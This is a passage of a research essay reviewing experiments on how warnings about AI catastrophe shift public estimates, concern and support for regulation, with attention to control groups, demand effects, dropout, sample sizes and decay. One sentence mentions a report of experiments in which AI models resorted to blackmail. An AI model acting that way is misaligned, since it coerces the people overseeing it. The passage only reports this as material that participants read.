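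The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a later attempt to bring the two sides together. Sceptics and worried participants looked for the points that divided them, but neither group moved much towards the other, and their estimates remained about 20 percentage points apart. Participants expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found to narrow that gap by about one point. They knew many of the arguments, so a large disagreement about the probability does not show that either side misunderstood the other.

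### Yankelovich's test of public judgment

Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster, distinguished mass opinion from public judgment. Mass opinion, which he also called raw opinion, is the answer people give when they have barely thought about a subject. People reach public judgment after looking at an issue from several points of view and facing the trade-offs. Yankelovich (2004), in *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice*, writes that raw opinion is unstable and grossly contradictory, and that people who hold it don't see the consequences of their view. A pollster can test for these flaws by repeating a question, comparing answers to related questions, and spelling out a policy's consequences.

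Yankelovich examined support for President Clinton's health-care plan in the 1990s. Across 17 polls, average support was 71%. It fell to 34% when pollsters pressed people about how firmly they held their views and people began to realise the plan had costs and inconveniences. Yankelovich complained that readers of polls can't tell whether 70% support is firm or could easily fall to 30%.

A researcher could test support for a halt to superintelligence in the same way. She could tell supporters that a halt might delay new medicines and would need inspectors in other countries' data centres, then ask whether they still favoured it. But she should also tell opponents what could happen without a halt. If Yankelovich's pollsters mentioned only the costs of the health plan, the 34% figure may reflect no more careful thought than the 71%.

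Yankelovich did not think consistency alone was enough, because people can hold a consistent ideology and still miss obvious facts. He also thought information played only a secondary role in forming judgment. If he was right, the AI systems that beat the debaters by supplying more facts may have moved people from one raw opinion to another.

### Why a reading check is not a test of understanding

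Many experimenters include a few questions to check that participants have read the text. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about AI and tested them after each article. They excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right. Of the 100 people who read the "Doomsday" articles, which were about AI catastrophe, 97 passed.

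This shows that nearly everyone in the group had paid attention. One article compared the power of future AI with that of nuclear weapons, and a reader could remember the comparison without knowing why anyone would make it, whether it was a good one, or how an AI system might hurt somebody. The articles had also been available just before the questions, so the answers can't show what people would remember in a month. Hou and colleagues used the check only to decide whose answers to keep, which is sensible, but a campaigner would be misusing it to report that 97% of readers "understood the risk".

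### Where studies go wrong

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread widely online, and within a week millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If a campaign had begun on 1 September and its organisers had surveyed the public that day and again on 30 September, they would probably have found a sharp rise in worry. Without a control group, they could not have known how much of that rise the campaign had caused.

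Even a short study can give misleading results without a control group. Hou and colleagues measured the effect of the Doomsday articles by comparing readers' answers before and after reading them. On some topics, including the loss of human control and safety testing, they asked different questions the second time, so people might seem to have changed their minds only because the new statements were easier to agree with. Four other groups answered the same questions after reading more neutral articles, and comparing the Doomsday readers with those groups would have removed this problem.

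People who choose to hear a message also differ from those who don't. Before the Harvard event began, the audience's median estimate of the risk was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. If a campaigner compares people who watched a video with people who didn't, much of the difference may have existed before the first group watched it.

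A third problem is the demand effect, where people guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Online experiments show little sign of it, though it may be more likely when people answer after a talk with the speaker still in the room. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with over 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no difference to the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis changed the results only in some cases.

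*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises the explanation that participants may not care enough to help the researchers. That would not be reassuring, because inattentive people will also respond less to a real message.

Demand effects can still matter when a message has a small effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, a study of 11 common tasks, de Quidt (2018) reports that deliberately hinting at the desired answer gave bounds on the effect that averaged 0.13 SD. That is modest compared with a shift of 0.5 SD, but more than twice an advertising effect of 0.05 SD. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* found that even strong pressure never reversed a result, but could create an apparent effect in large online samples when there was none. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026)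 conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. A campaign study could, for example, ask about AI among several other subjects and show the control group a message too.

Asking the same question before and after a message could also reveal the study's purpose to participants. An influential 2021 article found little sign of harm and recommended the practice because it makes estimates more precise. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that this conclusion is based on six experiments, all with convenience samples of people who take surveys fairly often.

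Some campaigners instead ask viewers whether a video changed their minds, which works badly. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people asked how their view has changed often report their current view instead. Someone who has distrusted AI companies for years may say that a film made her "much more worried" when she means she is very worried. Graham and Coppock suggest asking people what they would have thought if they had never received the information. According to the *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the usual question gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than this alternative.

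People will answer survey questions they have never considered. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on policy, since their answers change so much between interviews. Others replied that vague questions could cause the same instability. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* examined repeated answers to 183 items in a long-running American survey and found that most changes were short-lived or due to measurement error. Researchers studying a campaign therefore need to know how much people's answers vary when nobody has tried to persuade them.

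Offering a "don't know" option helps, but asking people how sure they are is less reliable. After an event at Harvard that lasted about an hour, confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this rise as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a fluent speaker can also make people feel that they understand something they couldn't explain.

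The last common problem is dropout. About 180 people attended the Harvard event, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 answered both. Comparing the same 89 people's answers in both surveys keeps the average from rising just because sceptics left, but the people who stayed to fill in the second form may have been those who liked the talk.

Excluding participants can cause the same problem. Hou and colleagues' reading check removed 38 of the 200 people who read one description of language models, but only 10 of the 200 who read the matching description of recommendation systems. Random assignment had made the groups alike, but after the exclusions the first group probably had a larger share of careful readers.

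### How many people a study needs

A study can avoid all these faults and still be too small. Lewis and Rao use a standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{N}{2}} \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in each group, $d$ is the effect in SDs, and $t$ shows how large the difference is compared with the differences that chance usually produces. Researchers commonly call a result significant when $t$ is above 1.96. If they aimed for exactly 1.96, bad luck would leave them below it half the time, so they usually aim for 2.8, which gives them an 80% chance of success. Rearranging the formula gives the number of people they need:

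$$N = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

A study needs about 256 people in each group to detect a message's effect if it is 0.25 SD. It needs 25 times as many, or about 6,400 in each group, if the effect is a fifth as large, at 0.05 SD.

If a campaigner runs that second message as an advertisement in some areas but not others, and only a fifth of the people in the targeted areas see it, the average effect across those areas falls from 0.05 to 0.01 SD. The study then needs about 160,000 people in each group. At $5 per interview, the survey would cost $1.6 million, a fifth of the maximum the Future of Life Institute said it might spend on its whole campaign. The study would need even more people if the campaigner assigned whole towns to get the advertisement or not, because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

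Researchers have two good ways to reduce the sample size they need. An advertising platform can show the control group an unrelated advertisement and record who saw it, so that researchers can compare only the people who saw the campaign's advertisement with those who saw the unrelated one. The campaigner can also interview people before the campaign. If their earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the required sample size by 64%, though some people will drop out between interviews.

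By the same calculation, the April 2023 study of news items, with 50 people for each item, could detect a difference between two items only if it was at least about 0.57 SD. So its ranking of *The Economist* above Fox News could easily be wrong. The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed had about 800 people for each political advertisement, enough to reliably detect an effect on vote choice of 7 points or more, but the average effects were between 0.8 and 2.3 points. Most of the campaigns could not have measured the effect of a single advertisement with any precision. The researchers could estimate the averages only because they combined hundreds of tests.

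Companies that sell ordinary products also struggle to measure the effects of their advertising. Lewis and Rao studied 25 online field experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. In a typical campaign, the advertiser spent 14 cents per person and needed an extra 35 cents of sales per person to earn a 25% return. But most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so individual sales had a standard deviation of $75. The 35-cent increase was therefore about 0.0047 standard deviations, and detecting it would take over 700,000 people in each group.

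It is easier to detect that advertising had an effect than to find out whether it was worth the money. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, report that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to break even might have lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

The problem is worse without an experiment. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people it targets were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, a simple comparison with everyone else would show a difference 600 times larger than the true effect.

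People's opinions about AI vary less than their purchases, and in that respect a campaign's effect is easier to measure than a retail advertisement's. But campaigners have to pay for nearly every survey answer, whereas a large retailer already has sales records for millions of customers.

### An evaluation that would separate attention from understanding

A researcher could randomly assign people to watch one of five ten-minute films with the same presenter:

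1. *Unrelated:* a film about deep-sea exploration.
2. *Warning:* AI could kill everyone, with striking images and famous people who are worried, but no reasons.
3. *Strong argument:* the case for extinction, step by step.
4. *Weak argument:* the same conclusion and just as many claims, but poor reasons, such as the plots of old films.
5. *Present harms:* lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children.

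The films are equally long, so viewing time can't explain a difference in effect between the warning and the strong argument. The weak argument tests whether viewers respond to the quality of the reasons or only to their number.

Participants would answer questions a week before the film, straight after it and four weeks later. They would first name three possible causes of human extinction, because the later questions would reveal the subject. Next they would estimate the chance of extinction from AI, with half the participants giving a percentage and half giving "1 in X". They would then explain how it could happen, give the best argument against it, and say when an off switch might fail. Finally, they would answer questions about safety testing, audits and a halt, both before and after a short account of what could go wrong with and without each policy.

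Straight after the film, the researcher would also offer everyone a link to a longer video with the full argument and record who watched it. At the four-week survey, a random half of each group would read a good rebuttal before giving their estimate.

The study would need 1,600 people per film to detect a difference of 0.1 SD between any two films after four weeks. If a quarter dropped out, it would have to start with about 10,700 people in total. It could detect a difference of about 0.14 SD among the 800 people in each group who read the rebuttal.

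The experiment could not show how many people would choose to watch each film at home. But the main views of how campaigns work predict different results after four weeks:

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reach first | People who saw the warning name AI about as often as those who saw the strong argument, and many of them watched the longer video |
| Argument first | People who saw the strong argument explain the risk best, and keep more of their change in belief, even after the rebuttal |
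| Present harms first | People who saw the film about jobs and children give the most support to testing and audits, whether or not they worry about extinction |
| Campaigns change little | No group differs much from the people who watched the deep-sea film |

If the warning only attracted attention, its viewers would name AI more often than the deep-sea group but explain the danger no better. Their estimates might also rise, which would mean the warning had changed their beliefs without improving their understanding. If the strong and weak arguments raised estimates equally, people were probably responding to the presenter or to the number of claims, and MIRI would have less reason to prefer careful argument to a simple warning. Some viewers of the strong argument might end up like Ruth, the hypothetical viewer who could explain the case but whose estimate stayed at 1%. A study that measured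 only probability estimates would record no effect on them.

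## How far one message moves beliefs about AI catastrophe

Several researchers have shown people one warning about AI and asked what they think afterwards. This is a simpler test than the five-film experiment, which nobody has yet run. On average, people rate the danger higher after a warning, but the rise is usually modest. The most impressive-sounding figures come from the studies with the weakest designs.

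### News items about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to inform the public about existential risks, ran two of the earliest studies. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each read or watched one of ten items, including a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before the item to 20.3% after it. They also listed three possible causes of extinction before and after. On average, 40% of them added AI to their list or moved it up, and the share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

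Readers of the summary disagreed about why the CNN clip had done so well. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and that most of the clip was an interview with a documentary film-maker who spoke very smoothly. The clip's result could also be luck, since there were only 50 people per item.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven new items to 350 Americans and added a question about how concerned they were.

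| News item | Named AI or moved it up | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 30–48% | 4 | 1.3 |
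| Fox News article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants shown an item from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time* had some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the items differed in content too. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky's article called for a shutdown of AI development. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website, and a commenter on the first study warned that its users are unusually liberal and educated. Fox might have done better in a more conservative sample. Researchers could test the idea properly by showing participants the same article under different outlets' logos.

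Neither study had a control group, and the scoring was lopsided. By the first study's published rules, a higher estimate counted as a rise in awareness and a lower one counted as no effect. Suppose 100 people don't change their minds at all but can't remember their first answer exactly, so 30 give a higher number, 30 a lower one and 40 the same. Under those rules, the article would have raised the awareness of 30 people. The average estimates don't have this flaw, because the falls cancel out the rises. It also matters less for the lists of causes, since only 12.3% of the April participants named AI beforehand and few could drop it. (In December 2022 the share was 6.9%. The Observatory describes the increase as 178%, but it is 78%.)

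### A warning compared with an argument about music

A 2024 poll shows how much estimates can move for reasons that have little to do with the message. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, two researchers gave each participant either one of ten arguments that AI is dangerous or a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. They introduced the music argument, like the others, as a reason to think AI threatened humanity. Participants estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after.

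After reading an argument, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points), from a starting average of 24%. The dummy argument about music raised estimates more than two of the real ones, and participants rated it the third most compelling of all eleven. Only about 45 people saw each argument, too few for a reliable ranking. Still, the music result suggests that part of the rise in any before-and-after study comes from politeness or from difficulty giving the same number twice. Answers moved most, in both directions, when participants used a slider.

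The rise of 1.3 points is much smaller than the Observatory's 6.8, and the two are hard to reconcile exactly. The Observatory used news stories and videos, many from well-known outlets, while AI Impacts used arguments from its own wiki. By 2024 people had also heard more about AI, and their estimates started about ten points higher. Still, anyone who quotes the 2023 figure should also quote the later one.

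An appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments in the poll, although campaigners rely on it constantly. A reader offered the plausible explanation that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while the typical participant had already answered 11%, so people who trusted the experts would have lowered their estimates. If that is right, the same text could still alarm someone who thinks the risk is zero.

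The researchers also got some unplanned evidence about the effect of counterarguments, which they had listed under each argument in their first small poll. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it, even though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The sample is very small, but nearly every other study of AI warnings has shown people only one side, and outside a survey critics usually reply.

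Not every reply to a warning about AI persuades people. Engagious also played its focus groups an optimistic script about AI, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. That script described benefits, whereas the counterarguments in the poll addressed the danger itself. Specific objections may weaken a campaign more than optimistic advertisements from AI companies do.

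### Fear, hope and support for regulation

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, included a control group, which the Observatory's studies lacked. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to the control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused them or if they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

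The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk "extremely low". Most answers still fell between these extremes.

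Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Campaigners might therefore have a reason to frighten people if they want a pause, but they have no clear reason to do so if they want a regulator.

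According to Johanna's analysis, readers found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect. The hopeful article seems to have increased support for regulation because its readers were more likely to think regulation would work. These explanations are less certain than the comparisons between articles, because Johanna could randomly assign the articles but not readers' reactions to them. For example, someone who already distrusts technology companies may be more frightened by an article about AI and also want more regulation, without the fear causing the support.

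Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intention to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Advocates of wide-reaching campaigns need people to do this, but the dissertation measured only what people said they would do.

Johanna acknowledges that this was a first study of its kind, done in one summer, and that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article per emotion, as Otto pointed out in a comment, so the fearful article may have differed from the hopeful one in some other way that mattered. The finding that a warning raises perceived risk has better support from Hoes and Gilardi, who found the same effect in two of their preregistered experiments with AI headlines.

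### A figure of 79 per cent

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they became more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after about three minutes of reading, and about 80% became more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that influencing the public is "highly tractable".

Wilson gave 100 people one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI systems might pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and family. Wilson had no control group and asked no questions before people read the texts. Afterwards, Wilson asked how the text had affected their concern, but Graham and Coppock found that people often answer that kind of question by giving their current view rather than how much it changed. A friend who was already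 worried, and had just read a worrying text at Wilson's request, would find it quite hard to say "no change". When AI Impacts asked people for an estimate before and after, only 20% raised theirs.

Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 and describes it as a moderate impact on concern. This statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the four texts differed in their effect. It would have been zero if all four had raised concern enormously and equally. Those differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the pilot cannot show that the story about gradual loss of control, which had the highest average, was the most effective.

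Wilson presents the study as a pilot and wants to run a larger one. The pilot recruited 80 strangers for $125.71. For a similar price, it could have included a control group, with 40 people reading something unrelated and everyone answering the same question about their current concern.

### Several pages of warnings

Hou and colleagues tested much more warning material between January and May 2026. Their "Doomsday" group read excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Four other groups read neutral articles about language models or about recommendation systems, which suggest products and videos. The Doomsday group had 97 people, and each of the others had between 162 and 191. The table shows how average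 answers changed on five-point scales.

| | Warning articles | Neutral articles (range across four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Belief that AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Worry about losing control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Hou and colleagues compared the same readers before and after, and found very strong evidence of a change in their views about society and strong evidence of a change in their views about safety testing. Readers of the neutral articles became slightly more positive on both, so the gap between them and the warning group was about half a point on each, larger than the before-and-after changes. Because the neutral articles were mildly reassuring, a group that read nothing about AI might have ended up between the two.

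The comparison between groups suggests that the warnings about AI catastrophe raised worry about losing control, although the last row seems to show that people who read them became less worried. The two surveys used different statements. One statement in the first survey was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while one in the second was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read the warnings. Relative to where they started, they ended up about 0.2 points more worried than readers of the articles about language models, and about 0.6 points more than readers of the articles about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues, however, call their result on this question inconclusive.

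The experiment was mainly designed to test whether human-like descriptions of AI change what people think of it. Half of the neutral articles had phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half had plainer versions of the same sentences. Averaged over both technologies, the wording changed the answers to each of the three questions in the table by about 0.03 points or less. The articles' subject therefore mattered far more than how human the AI sounded.

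Hou and colleagues did not edit the wording of the warning articles, so they cannot say whether human-like language in them matters. It might, since the argument that AI could cause extinction depends on explaining how a computer program could have goals. They report that people who read the warnings then described a chatbot in more human terms. They call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor (a measure of how much better the data fit a real change than no change) was 2.67, and by their own standard anything under 3 is inconclusive.

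Nobody in this experiment estimated the chance of a catastrophe. A reader could lose confidence in safety testing because of the blackmail experiments and still think extinction is absurd.

### What remains a month later

Every result so far comes from questions that people answered straight after the message. Participants appear to have been questioned again later in only one experiment on AI risk. In 2016, Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date, and he reported the results in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Four of the essays argued that AI could be dangerous. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation.

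Average concern rose by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and people who read the AI essays were significantly more concerned than the placebo group. The four essays did not differ significantly in their effect, though the writer of one says it was about a fifth as long as the others. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of each essay were still more concerned than the placebo group.

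Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. People came to think it more likely that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8 out of 10) and that it would defeat humanity if it did (from 6.8 to 7.1). Readers of essays that focused on a particular step did not clearly change their views more on that step. Alexander wondered whether people who became more worried in general had raised all their answers, but the data were too noisy to tell.

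The participants were unusual. About 60% already knew the debate fairly well, only about 2% had never heard of it, and they were reading a blog whose author took the risk seriously. A commenter suggested that some had agreed with the essays out of politeness. Alexander had partly guarded against this by giving the first set of questions to only half the readers, so that the rest had no earlier answer to raise. Both halves gave similar answers in the end. The number of responses also fell from 3,627 to 2,347 between the two surveys. If people who had lost interest in AI were less likely to return, the two-thirds figure is too high.

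Experiments on ordinary political issues suggest faster decay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with an AI system that tried to persuade them, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In a longer follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

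These rates give a rough idea of what might happen to the rise of 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study, if all of it was real:

| Time since the message | Share remaining | Rise in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 100% | 6.8 points |
| One month, at the rate for Alexander's readers | about 67% | 4.5 points |
| One month, at the rate for political conversations | 36–42% | 2.4–2.9 points |
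| About ten months, at the rate for AI persuaders | 14% | 1 point |

The true figures could be lower, because people took part in those political conversations for several minutes and may remember them better than a news clip. They could also be higher if later news about AI reminds people of the warning.

### Films, books and long videos

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of any of the films, books or long videos that campaigners released in 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence comes from the Harvard book event, where Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the event had no control group. MIRI, ControlAI and 80,000 Hours have spent a good deal of money and effort on such material, but they know far more about how many people saw it than about how it affected them.

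A basic test of a half-hour video would need about 512 people to detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, with half of them watching something unrelated. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average. At that rate, the test would cost about $8,400 before the recruitment website's fees, roughly a thousandth of what the Future of Life Institute said it might spend on advertising. A second survey a month later would cost extra, but probably less than the first, since nobody would have to watch the video again.

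### The effects side by side

| Study | People | Compared with | Change straight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | about 3,000 blog readers | Placebo essay | Concern up 0.5 on a ten-point scale (before and after) |
| Otto | 500 Americans and Dutch | Own earlier answers | Estimate up 6.8 percentage points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans | Own earlier answers | Estimate up 4 to 11 points; concern up 0.7 to 1.5 out of 10 |
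| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Control group | "Extremely high" risk: 9% after the fearful article, 2% in the control group |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons in three experiments | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| AI Impacts | about 500 Americans in the main poll | Own earlier answers, plus a control argument | Estimate up about 1.3 points |
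| Wilson | 100 Americans | Nothing | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans who read warnings | Own earlier answers; neutral articles | Confidence in safety testing down 0.32 and view of AI's impact down 0.40 on five-point scales |

Four of these studies randomly assigned people to read either a warning or something else, and found a difference between the groups. The warnings therefore had a real effect, beyond people's habit of giving higher numbers the second time they are asked. Apart from Wilson's percentage, most average changes were between 3% and 12% of the length of the scale. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% before a warning might typically say 11% to 17% afterwards.

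The catastrophe headlines had about five times the effect that Coppock and colleagues found for one election advertisement, on a scale of the same length. People read five headlines with short texts, so the comparison overstates the headlines' relative effect, but it is consistent with the idea that views on an unfamiliar danger are easier to change than views on a famous politician. Nobody has measured how a warning about AI affects someone who sees it between two other videos.

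## Whether people come to understand the risk

Someone who raises her estimate of the danger after a warning may have followed the argument or may just trust the person who made it. The short-message experiments mostly collected ratings, not reasons, so they can't show which happened. The Harvard event in March 2026 seems a better place to look for reasoning, because the audience spent an hour on the argument and heard objections to it.

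### An hour with the argument

Nate Soares talked for about 13 minutes, spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want.

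Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more because the answer ranges were so wide. Most of the audience, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times. Of the others, 29 went up and six went down. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
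|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares interpret these changes as belief updating rather than confusion, partly because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29).

Deference to the speaker would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a newcomer started at 50%, like the audience as a whole, and took Soares to be about 95% sure. If she gave his view 27% of the weight and her own 73%, she would end up at about 62%:

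$$0.73 \times 50 + 0.27 \times 95 \approx 62$$

A newcomer could raise her estimate of the risk by 12 points, the average for newcomers, without following the reasoning. She would probably also feel more confident, as the newcomers did, because she had learned that Soares, who works on the problem, is even more worried than she is. A self-described expert would hardly change her estimate, because she already had a view of her own and would give Soares's less weight.

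People's estimates before the event also give some reason to doubt that the argument itself caused the increase. Those who knew the subject well did not give clearly higher estimates than those who knew little about it. If learning the argument raised estimates by 12 points and the effect lasted, people who had learned it earlier should have started higher. Perhaps the effect fades, or perhaps people who read more also come across good objections. Newcomers who choose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may also be unusually worried to begin with.

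Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections, such as the one about human writing. If so, the same conversation gave some people reasons to worry more and others reasons to worry less, which would be a sign that they had thought about the arguments. But only two experts changed their answers. Soares was also the speaker and Kestin the moderator, so neither was a disinterested judge of the audience's reasoning.

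It would have helped a great deal to ask people, both before and after, "What is the main reason for your estimate?" Someone who had deferred to Soares would have little to write except that he seemed to know what he was talking about. To identify people who merely repeated his words, the researchers could also have asked whether learning from human writing makes an AI system safer, and why. A thoughtful answer would be evidence of reasoning whether or not it agreed with Soares.

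### Feeling close to a risk

Campaigners often try to make a remote danger feel personal. They can do this very well without telling people how likely the danger is.

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the As-If Machine, a story-writing system that asks for details about a person's life, writes the opening of a story set in that life, and suggests phrases as the person continues it. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, users spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to grants for training doctors. In another, with 894 participants, users wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their everyday lives. For comparison, some participants read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

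People who wrote about science funding felt 0.80 standard deviations closer to the issue than people who wrote about something unrelated, and those who wrote about satellites felt 0.90 closer. Support for related policies rose by 0.67 in the satellite experiment. In the science experiment it rose by only 0.10, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers think the difference arose because people already had opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. Among participants who said they knew little about science funding, the story did raise support, by 0.21 SD. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two experiments also measured policy support with different questions.

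The extinction argument is probably more like satellite security, because few people have a settled view of either. A personal story about an AI takeover might therefore increase support for regulation a lot, but it is unclear whether readers would understand the danger any better.

Some participants clearly learned something. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked what had worked in the satellite experiment, about a third of the useful answers described discovering how much of ordinary life, including card payments, depends on satellites. Knowing how a harm would affect you is part of understanding the risk. But about one in six complaints was that the story described personal disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how policy could prevent it. Over a third were about plausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

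Neither experiment measured how likely people thought the event was, and a story can be vivid even if the event is unlikely. To show other researchers how to adapt the system, the team used a scenario in which gravity stops working. The team also warns that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel personally relevant. A campaigner who measured only closeness couldn't tell if she had done this by accident.

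Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) did ask about likelihood in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, a study on climate change. They showed 1,654 American parents two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported climate policy and one in which the public had rejected it. Some parents read a factual report, while others read AI-written letters describing the same two futures, written as if from either a stranger or their own child, using the child's name and age.

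The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 by more than half a point on the researchers' scale. They had no detectable effect on support for climate policy, which changed by −0.01 on a seven-point scale after the stranger's letters and −0.05 after the child's. Each parent also received a 50-cent bonus that they could give to a tree-planting charity. Those who read the letters were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to donate it, but that difference could have been chance. A letter from a parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger, which is surprising if the aim is to make the danger personal.

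The letters did not clearly change how likely parents thought the bad future was. They made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points after the stranger's letters and 0.30 after the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Even so, trying to inspire people with a vivid, appealing picture of a world that avoided disaster may make that world harder to believe in.

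The researchers kept only parents who had opened both futures, as planned, which left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. They had intended the groups to be equal, so parents seem to have been more likely to stop reading the letters than the report. Those who finished the letters may have been more sympathetic from the start, which could have inflated the rise in empathy. This possible bias makes the lack of any rise in policy support more striking.

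### Thinking about what extinction would mean

A person can follow every step of the argument about AI and still not have considered what would be lost. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes:

- no catastrophe;
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population;
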